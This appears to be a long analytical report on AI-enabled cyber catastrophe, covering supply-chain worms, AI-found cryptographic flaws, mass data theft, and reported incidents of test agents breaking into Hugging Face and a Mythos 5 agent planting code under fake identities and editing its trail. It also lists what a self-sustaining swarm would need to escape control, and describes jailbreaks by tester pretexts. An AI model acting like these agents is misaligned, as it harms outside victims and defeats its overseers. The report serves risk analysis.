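Attackers can get a similar reach through free software components. Most programs contain many pieces that other people wrote, which developers download from public collections such as npm, the main one for the programming language JavaScript. In September 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm looked for the developer's publishing passwords and keys and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the bad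 packages. Companies that run such collections can do this centrally, a form of control that nobody had over Code Red.

A firm can protect itself from poisoned updates by waiting a few days before installing any update, since someone else will usually have found the problem by then. But the delay also leaves it exposed to the flaws that updates fix. As AI shortens the time between a patch and an exploit, waiting becomes riskier, and firms that respond by installing every update immediately become easier to attack through a supplier.

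Healey describes supply-chain attacks as a way to turn one success into hundreds or thousands of further intrusions. His examples include the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose software manages corporate networks. About 18,000 customers installed the malicious update, but the US government found that the attackers then broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attackers were Russian spies who chose their targets carefully, and each intrusion took skilled work. If an AI agent did that work for a few hundred dollars, as in the tests on simulated networks, an attacker could follow up on all 18,000.

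### CopyFail and the cloud

Cloud companies are another kind of shared supplier. They rent out computing power and often run different customers' programs on the same physical machine. One way to separate these programs is to put each in a *container*, which is meant to stop it from touching anything outside. But all the containers on a machine share one copy of the Linux kernel. On 29 April 2026, the Korean security firm Theori published a short program that broke this separation using CopyFail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017. According to *August 29 2026 a scenario* (Alderson, 2026), an AI tool found the flaw in four months after people had missed it for nine years.

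Alderson calls CopyFail a near miss. Patches were slow to reach users, partly because the Linux kernel's security team advises against warning the makers of Linux distributions such as Ubuntu in advance. Many of these makers therefore learned of the flaw only when it became public.

He then imagines what a worse flaw of the same kind might do. In his story, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, starts crashing at 08:32 UTC on a Saturday, and Microsoft's Azure follows within two hours. By noon, the largest and third-largest card processors in Europe have stopped taking payments. Both processors have plans to move to another cloud, but so does everyone else, and one small provider gets 10,000 requests a second for new machines and uses up its spare capacity in less than a minute. AWS and Azure can't restart properly because the systems that manage the restart collapse under traffic from all the machines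 coming back online. Their engineers also struggle to talk to each other because their chat and email programs run on the same clouds. The first servers return after 15 hours.

A 17-year-old in Lyon wants to play pirated games on his PlayStation, so he asks an AI agent, running on an open-weight model without safeguards, to break the console's protections. The agent finds a flaw that also works on cloud servers and suggests using them to mine cryptocurrency. But it makes a programming mistake that crashes the servers, and world leaders wrongly blame hostile states.

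The date passed without such an attack, as Alderson had expected. The story's technical premise is also a stretch. CopyFail broke the barrier between containers, whereas the fictional flaw breaks the *hypervisor*, a stronger barrier that gives each customer what looks like a separate computer. Azure's hypervisor is Microsoft's own and AWS's is a different design, so a single flaw in Linux would probably not defeat both. The PlayStation runs yet another operating system. Alderson argues that old, subtle flaws like CopyFail remain undiscovered in every hypervisor, which is plausible, but his story would need several separate flaws.

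A firm that plans to switch to a second cloud when its first one fails may find no room there. If the first is AWS, thousands of other firms will be trying to move at the same moment. Alderson writes that the recovery plans he has seen at large enterprises mostly leave this out. If two clouds each had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, both would fail together on one day in 10,000, but a firm would be that safe only if the second cloud always had room for it. Even a firm with its own spare computers may depend on outside services for payments or logins that run on the cloud that failed.

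### If the mathematics broke

Computers use cryptography for two main jobs. *Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A *digital signature* proves who sent something and that nobody has changed it. When a browser opens a bank's website, it uses a signature to check that the site belongs to the bank, and then encrypts the data they exchange.

Attackers who could forge a common type of digital signature could pose as a bank. They could also sign malicious updates that customers' machines would accept as genuine. If they could deliver those updates too, they would have a software supplier's reach without having to break into the supplier. Attackers who broke a common form of encryption could read private traffic, including traffic they had recorded years earlier, which no patch could make secret again.

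Most cryptographic flaws are programming mistakes in one product, and its developer can fix them. A flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is worse because it affects every program that uses the method, even those written correctly. Fixing it means replacing the method in browsers, servers, phones and bank cards, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one.

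In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a mathematical flaw of this kind in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers and a candidate for a US government standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's underlying mathematical structure and used it to recover secret keys much faster. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model usage. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

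The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length in bits. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the original security, but it would also remove most of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

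HAWK was not in use, so no one had to repair anything. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental. The attack doesn't work against the other candidates. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Even that attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

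The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), expects ciphers such as AES to hold up better than *public-key* methods, which include digital signatures. Designers can make a cipher as messy as they like, which makes it hard to untangle. Public-key methods need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for the key's owner, who has a secret shortcut. Mathematicians have found only a handful of suitable problems, and Green thinks too few people have studied them to be sure that no good attack remains to be found. The attack on HAWK worried him because it needed no new mathematics, only known tools that Mythos Preview applied more thoroughly than anyone had before.

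The oldest of these problems in wide use is factoring. RSA, a public-key method from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers test its strength on a set of published challenge numbers. In February 2020, a team from France and the United States factored RSA-250, which has 829 binary digits (bits). The computation took the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives 3 September 2026 as the date Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260. The 896-bit RSA-896 was factored 16 days later, with help from Claude.

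Keys in use today normally have at least 2,048 bits, and the difficulty of factoring them rises much faster than their length. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates RSA-260 as roughly equal in strength to a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. The standard formula for the fastest known factoring method puts RSA-896 at about 75 bits and a 2,048-bit key at about 110. Each extra bit of strength doubles the work, so the 2,048-bit key is tens of billions of times harder to factor than RSA-896. Scaling up from the work done on RSA-250 gives an estimate of hundreds of trillions of core-years. Some old equipment still uses 1,024-bit keys, which by the same formula are only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896.

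The pace in September was more surprising than the sizes. The record grew by 33 bits in six and a half years and then by 34 bits in 16 days. Part of that jump may only reflect how few people had tried, since a new record takes a lot of computing and brings little reward. Faster hardware and better programs won't close a gap of tens of billions, but a new method could. The formula can't be used to estimate how likely an AI model is to find one.

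Green thinks the timing is somewhat lucky. Governments and companies are already replacing RSA and similar methods with quantum-resistant ones, so AI models can attack the candidate replacements before the world depends on them. Many systems also combine an old method with a new one during the changeover, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. If a model did break a method in use, the outcome would depend heavily on who was running the model. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers about a month's notice, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency would have strong reasons to keep such a break secret.

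### What keeps an attack from reaching everyone

Healey quotes security experts who explained in 2003 that the early worms spread so quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. That is less true now. An exploit usually works only on particular versions of a program, and sometimes only with particular settings. Code Red II, a separate worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, took over machines running Windows 2000 but only crashed those running Windows NT. WannaCry could infect only Windows 8 and earlier versions, which ran on about 400 million of the world's roughly two billion computers. Microsoft knew of no infected Windows 10 machines.

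Firewalls, which block unwanted connections from outside, are a second barrier. A worm that picks addresses at random cannot reach a machine that does not accept connections from the internet. But many firewalls let email through, and the Nimda worm of September 2001 spread in at least five ways, including email and infected web pages, so it could get past them. Once a worm is inside a network, there are often few internal barriers to its spread.

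These obstacles explain why even insurers' worst cases involve only a small fraction of the world's computers. Halstead and Righetti review three scenarios that Lloyd's of London published in 2019, in which ransomware arrives by email and then spreads through company networks. They calculate that the ransomware would encrypt 30 to 73 million computers, or about 1.5% to 3.6% of the world's total. Lloyd's assumed that a worm would rarely infect more than about 40% of a company's machines, but some victims in 2017 lost far more than that. An exploit that didn't need anyone to open an email might also reach more companies. Still, 3.6% is several times the share of computers that failed in the CrowdStrike incident, and encrypted computers would be much harder to restore.

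Worms have also become rarer. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major ones since 1999, and only WannaCry and NotPetya appeared after 2008. Email filters now stop most malicious attachments. In 2004, Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. Malware also came to take more work to write. In one sample, the average program took about one month of a person's work in 2000 and ten months in 2018.

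AI is most likely to remove that last barrier. Variety protects the internet against any single exploit, but an attacker with several exploits for different systems could get around much of it, as Nimda did with its five routes. Building such a collection used to take a well-funded team. Healey cites a test in which Mythos Preview produced eight distinct exploits within a few hours for well under $20,000. All of them relied on known vulnerabilities, so they would not have worked on patched machines.

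## AI agents that attack without orders

Code Red, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all had human authors. A collapse could also start without anyone intending an attack, if AI agents broke into other people's computers while working on a task that did not call for it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this on a small scale in July 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that it could happen across the whole internet.

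### Amodei's warning

The warning takes up one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly able to help build their successors. He also wrote that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

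The break-in did little economic damage. Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as *misaligned* (doing things its developers did not want) but more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet ...". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected it to grow if models became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Halstead and Righetti estimated around $100 billion in damage for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms.

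Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027. He forecast what a swarm could do by then, but gave no probability that one would do it. He also did not explain how the swarm would spread or how he estimated the damage. Sabin reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had skipped the steps between concept and reality.

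Amodei also has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. This is a good reason not to take his forecast on trust. The July evidence is less open to this objection because most of it comes from OpenAI, AISI and outside investigators, and some of it embarrasses Anthropic.

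In November, Amodei turned his plan into legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent evaluators working inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposed stopping development altogether.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test that OpenAI was using to measure how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble. OpenAI ran that model with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and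 without internet access.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on them. Some found ways onto the internet to look for answers, and some left notes in a shared system where other agents could read them. The notes grew into a message board. During the break-in, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

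By 4 July the agents were so active that they had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Within days they had found other people's Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and used them, along with previously unknown flaws, to get into Hugging Face's servers. According to an independent review by the research institute METR, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

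The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. Others gained full administrative control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It began stopping the tests only after a security alert on 19 July. It then locked away the research model and delayed its next big training runs.

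None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked whether a solver had used the right method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI's examples suggest the swarm was less disciplined than the "fanatically devoted collective" Amodei described. Agents got in each other's way, and some read the message board and declined to join in. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

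### An attempt to plant code, and another pause

At the end of the same month, agents attacked outsiders during a test at AISI. The institute had given them internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

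In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

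AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert. This incident resembles the collapse scenario more than the Hugging Face break-in does, although it did less damage. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have reached the project's users much as Shai-Hulud's infected packages reached theirs.

Anthropic had disclosed similar trouble with three of its own models, including Mythos 5, in July, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer and temporarily paused some training, but another research model still gained limited internet access in September. In response, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).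 It now trains its leading models without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### What a swarm would need

A swarm would need five things to become the botnet Amodei described. The July agents had some of them.

1. Access to a capable model. The agents had this because OpenAI and AISI were running the models. Outsiders can now get something similar, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, hacks about as well as Mythos 5.
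2. Computing power that nobody else can switch off. OpenAI and AISI reported no case of an agent moving its model onto outside hardware.
3. The ability to spread. The agents at Hugging Face went from one server to dozens, but they did not set off a chain of infections from company to company. AI can help to build such a chain. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to make a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and pass to the victim's contacts without a click, as Sabin noted. People directed that project.
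4. Survival of clean-up. The message board came back after OpenAI wiped it, but only because OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks found new ways around the restrictions. A botnet would have to survive while its victims were trying to remove it and nobody was restarting it.
5. A goal that keeps it going. The agents were looking for answers to a test, so their reason for attacking ended with the test. However, some of them drifted away from their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group, which would be useful for almost any goal.

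Computing power is probably the tightest limit. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing because it runs on its victims' machines. Rob T. Lee, of the security training organisation SANS Institute, told Sabin that an AI swarm would also need a model and the processors to run it. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and block it, while anyone using an open model has to pay for the hardware. Lee said there has never been such a clear constraint on botnets.

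In Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. As a rough estimate, breaking into a million organisations separately at that rate would cost $168 million. Finishing within a week would take about 92,000 agents working around the clock, compared with the 1,200 on the message board in July. Stealing that much computing power without anyone noticing would be hard.

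A swarm might need far less if it found a flaw that millions of machines share. It also would not need to run a model on every machine. A few thousand agents on powerful hardware could control millions of hijacked cameras and routers, which are much too weak to run such a model themselves. Lee's leash therefore limits the number of agents more than the size of the botnet.

An agent might also escape its developer's control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described how in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The agent would run on a cloud company's hardware, either by paying for it or by hiding among an unwitting customer's programs. It could then hack more hardware or look for money, such as Bitcoin, to rent some. By then, its developer would be unable to turn it off.

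In July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents because they were running on its own computers, but nobody did in the 11 days between the return of the message board and the alert that exposed them. One team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise what was going on.

### Rogue agents or careless people

Some researchers object to calling these agents "rogue." Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do." He called the security around the test "extremely lax" and said that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, considers the break-in an example of negligence, although he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

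Much of what OpenAI published supports them. The company thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents worked in teams, and it found that training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating. In later tests using ExploitGym, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make a model's attacks on the surrounding systems more than 100 times less frequent. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

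However, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Misalignment in Amodei's sense occurs when training rewards one kind of behaviour but produces another that the developers did not want, so Misra and Amodei are largely describing the same event in different words. Veiga defines going rogue as taking action beyond the assigned task, which the agents did. They did not need a secret agenda to do so, and an agent without one can still do a great deal of damage. The outage at OpenAI in early July was only a side effect of the agents' heavy activity.

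The AISI case is harder to blame on the set-up alone, because agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. In a number of other runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This happened to be true in the repeated tests, but in July the model had reasoned in the same way about a real maintainer. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so the problem does not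 seem specific to Anthropic's training.

Even if negligence explains most of what happened, that is not very reassuring, because OpenAI and AISI employ more safety specialists than almost anyone who will download an open model. Suppose that agents attack outsiders in one run in 100 without safeguards, and in one run in 10,000 with them. An organisation that used the safeguards would still be responsible for 100 attacks in a million runs. The real rate should be much lower, because few everyday tasks resemble an impossible hacking test, but anyone who runs an open model can leave the safeguards out.

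The critics have a stronger case against the words "entire internet". Numa Dhamani, of the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that taking over all of it would be expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because it has so many different networks and technologies. That variety also limited WannaCry. If Amodei meant the phrase literally, his forecast is very unlikely to come true by September 2027. A collapse would require much less than a complete takeover. The CrowdStrike failure involved only one widely used software supplier, and Rahul Madduluri, of the security firm Doppel, thinks a persistent swarm could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few.

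Some critics also object that talk of disaster draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026) makes this argument about AI in general, including its use in war, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. In a Financial Times article by Tom Wilson on 21 November 2026, Robert Lee of the industrial security firm Dragos (not Rob T. Lee of SANS) argued that worst cases distract from present hacking attacks.

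That is good advice for a company with a network to protect. Criminals and states already direct AI agents against such companies, and the patching and monitoring that stop those agents would also help against an agent acting without orders. It is worse advice for AI developers, because outsiders cannot contain a model that a developer is testing. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and it did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July.

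## How personal data could be stolen and used on a mass scale

To expose private data on a mass scale, a human thief or an AI agent that has broken in still has to find the data, copy it out, sort it, and then sell, publish or otherwise use it. The economist Tyler Cowen described the extreme case at Harvard in April 2026, when he said it was a real possibility that "in the medium term, just everything comes out" (Harvard Gazette, *Got personal financial, medical data you'd like to keep private?*, 2026).

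Cowen's other remarks suggest that the exposure would be more uneven. He expected about 50 institutions to be well protected, and he thought records of what people had done on Amazon and Facebook were safest because those companies have the money to prepare. He expected smaller government offices to do worst. He also spoke of "the medium term", which is much longer than the days or weeks of a collapse.

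### Finding the data and getting past encryption

An intruder often starts on an unimportant machine or account and has to find the database with the customer records. This used to take skill, because every organisation arranges its systems differently. In many of the thefts described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the criminals had Claude do the search. They told it what kind of data they wanted, and it explored the network, wrote scripts and kept trying until it had the data. At one software company, the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

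Encryption protects most of this data against only some kinds of theft. Companies encrypt their disks and internet traffic, which stops someone who steals a disk or taps a cable from reading the data. But a bank's programs have to decrypt account records to display them, so an intruder who takes over one of those programs, or logs in as an employee, can read them too. Most email, search histories and medical files are vulnerable in the same way.

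*End-to-end encryption* is stronger because only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. A thief who copied everything on the company's servers would get scrambled messages. WhatsApp, which had 3.5 billion active accounts in early 2025, uses it. But its servers have to tell users which of their contacts have an account. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, 2025) showed that this feature could be used to list accounts by the billion without breaking any encryption. The list revealed which phone numbers were in use, but not anyone's messages. It also showed that nearly half the numbers from a 2021 Facebook leak were still active on WhatsApp, so a stolen list can stay useful to scammers for years.

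Thieves can also attack the devices at either end of a conversation. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to browsers it controlled, the way a user might link a laptop. It exported their conversations in bulk and turned off read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice. At least two of the targets were former senior Ukrainian officials. Doing the same to billions of people would take a flaw that most phones share, a worm like the one Calif's researchers built for WeChat, or a break in the cryptography.

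### How long the copying takes

Suppose that thieves did gain access to the private text of five billion people, which is most of the world's internet users. One megabyte holds about a million characters, enough for several years of many people's messages. The copying time in seconds is

people × bytes per person × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second.

Copying one megabyte of data for each of five billion people at one terabit (a trillion bits) per second would take 5,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. The thieves could reach that speed by combining a thousand fast home fibre lines.

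The table also includes a smaller amount and a larger one. The smaller one is based on the theft of about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, which included 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, 2026). Those records averaged at most about 0.8 kilobytes each.

| Data per person | Total for five billion people | Copying time at one terabit per second | 20-terabyte disks needed |
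|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kilobytes (a tax record) | 4 terabytes | 32 seconds | 1 |
| 1 megabyte (messages and other text) | 5 petabytes | 11 hours | 250 |
| 1 gigabyte (photos and files) | 5 exabytes | 463 days | 250,000 |

Basic identity records for everyone online would fit on one disk, and a criminal group could afford to store a megabyte of text for each person. Photos and full archives are much larger. One phone photo often takes up more than a megabyte, and copying a gigabyte from everyone would take more than a year. A sudden worldwide exposure would therefore consist mostly of text, which thieves could use to decide whose photos were worth taking.

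The thieves would also have to avoid notice. If the five petabytes were spread evenly over 10,000 organisations and the thieves took a week, each organisation would lose 500 gigabytes at 6.6 megabits per second, about the rate of one high-definition video stream. That would be easy to miss, but it would take 10,000 successful break-ins in a short time. The thieves could make far fewer break-ins by targeting the handful of large companies that hold much of the world's email, but those companies have some of the best-defended networks. Either way, getting access is much harder than copying the data, so a literal "everything comes out" is very unlikely within weeks.

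### One break-in, many victims

Thieves can avoid part of this problem by attacking a supplier that holds or can reach many organisations' data. Three large thefts worked this way before criminals had AI agents that could do most of the work:

- **MOVEit, 2023.** The criminal group Cl0p found a zero-day in MOVEit, a program that companies use to send large files, and copied data from its users over a few days in late May. The security firm Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people. Cl0p didn't lock any files. It simply threatened to publish what it had taken.
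- **Snowflake, 2024.** Criminals logged in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores companies' data in the cloud. They used passwords that malware had stolen earlier, on accounts that did not ask for a second proof of identity. As many as 165 companies were exposed. AT&T lost records of who had called or texted whom for nearly all its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022, though not the content of the messages.
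- **Salesloft Drift, 2025.** Drift is a sales chatbot that had permission to read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Attackers stole the digital tokens that gave Drift this access and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations in about ten days in August. They then searched the data for passwords to other systems.

Stealing the data of five billion people would take more than 50 thefts the size of the MOVEit one, with no victim in common. But each of these campaigns needed only one flaw or one kind of stolen login, and some of the stolen data could be used for further break-ins.

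AI agents have since made this kind of theft faster. Anthropic describes several groups of criminals who seem to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One group broke into a company that sells online software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In an attack on another software supplier, the attacker used Claude to help extract data from thousands of customer organisations. The criminals also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom.

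Anthropic found no cases of malicious hacking that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. These criminals used weaker models and familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords and attacking unpatched devices. They still had to choose targets and decide how to make money from the data themselves, which limits how many victims one group can handle.

### AI-run espionage and crime

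The first well-documented cyberattack in which AI agents did most of the work was an espionage campaign. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent two to six hours getting into a database, copying it and sorting the contents by intelligence value, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes checking the results and approving what to take.

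The spies got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. This was a serious obstacle in 2025, but it is less serious for a thief who wants millions of records and doesn't mind if some of them are wrong.

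The theft from the Mexican government affected far more people. From December 2025, someone used Claude Code to attack the federal tax authority, then other federal, state and city bodies. The security firm Gambit found evidence of the attack online, including long conversations with Claude. The stolen data included 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so these must include companies, dead people or duplicates. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the stolen data also included 15.5 million vehicle records, with number plates, names and addresses.

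SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on the agencies' computers. Claude at first warned that a request to delete logs was a red flag, since legitimate testers document their work. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave it detailed instructions, which got past the safeguards.

Some of Gambit's account is disputed. The national electoral institute found no sign of a breach, and the state of Jalisco denied being breached. OpenAI told Claims Journal that its tools had refused the attacker's requests, whereas ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped to analyse the stolen data. Gambit also had a commercial interest, as it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated and confirmed that a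 user had bypassed Claude's safeguards. Nobody has established what the attacker did with the records, if anything.

By October 2026, such attacks had become cheap enough to run against long lists of targets. Snorre Fagerland, of the security firm NorForge, found more than 20 control panels, left open to the internet, that criminals were probably using to run Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents working towards a goal. His *Inside Cairn* (2026) links 14 of the panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to one Chinese-speaking operation. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identifies some of the victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

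The agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and broke into about 100, using about $5,000 worth of AI, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). That is about $4 per attempt and $50 per success. By the earlier formula, the attack was worth making if the average break-in would bring in more than $50, and a break-in at an online shop that takes card payments could easily bring in more than that.

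Although the campaign is good evidence that break-ins can be cheap, it provides little evidence of mass data theft. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and that SharkNinja, a home appliance maker, said the affected site didn't hold any. A different Cairn user did steal credit card details. The hacker behind the main operation seems to have wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems, so the companies' statements about what had been taken by October may not show how much harm the operation could do later.

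AI played a different role in each of three other operations against targets in Japan. The first used 44 AI agents to look for weaknesses in at least 19 organisations. In the second, a person led the attack with help from a language model, and took land records, business records and email from a mapping server that still had its default password. In the third, the operator used AI only to write tools. The security firm TrendAI, quoted in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

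### What AI changes after the theft

A thief who stole a million mailboxes could once do little with most of them. Programs could search for card numbers, but a person had to read the messages to find an affair or a hidden illness. Criminals therefore had to choose between simple attacks on many people and tailored attacks on a few. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would make tailored attacks on many people possible.

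Researchers tested whether a language model could find sensitive information in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its results were false alarms. The language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its results were correct. Without human help, it also found material for blackmail, such as an executive's affair with another employee.

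The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per person. At that rate, reading the mail of five billion people would cost $2 billion to $3.3 billion, so in 2025 it would have cost much more than the disks. But Carlini and colleagues note that a small model had already outperformed the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of its price. If prices fell another hundredfold, the cost would be $20 million to $33 million. Thieves could also save money by running a cheap search first and using a model only on the mailboxes that looked promising.

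Criminals were already using AI this way in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude sorted the stolen records, calculated each ransom from the victim's finances, and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. It also planned ways to make money from the data, including selling it to other criminals and extorting the people named in it. Anthropic published a simulated example of a plan for one organisation, which recommended extorting the organisation first and listed threatening its biggest donors as another option.

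Stolen email makes fraud more convincing. A thief who reads a family's email can learn that they are buying a house, who their lawyer is and when the deposit is due. The thief can then send a fake message with new bank details on the right day and in the right tone. The usual advice for spotting scams, such as looking for bad grammar and generic greetings, is not much use against such a message.

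AI can also make old leaks more harmful. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets, and broke into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks and the new thefts, and published it on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides who runs a site. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The data included national health numbers and information from breaches of the justice system. Anthropic says one person built the whole platform. Something close to a mass exposure could therefore happen without a new mass theft, if someone made the leaks of the past 15 years easy to search.

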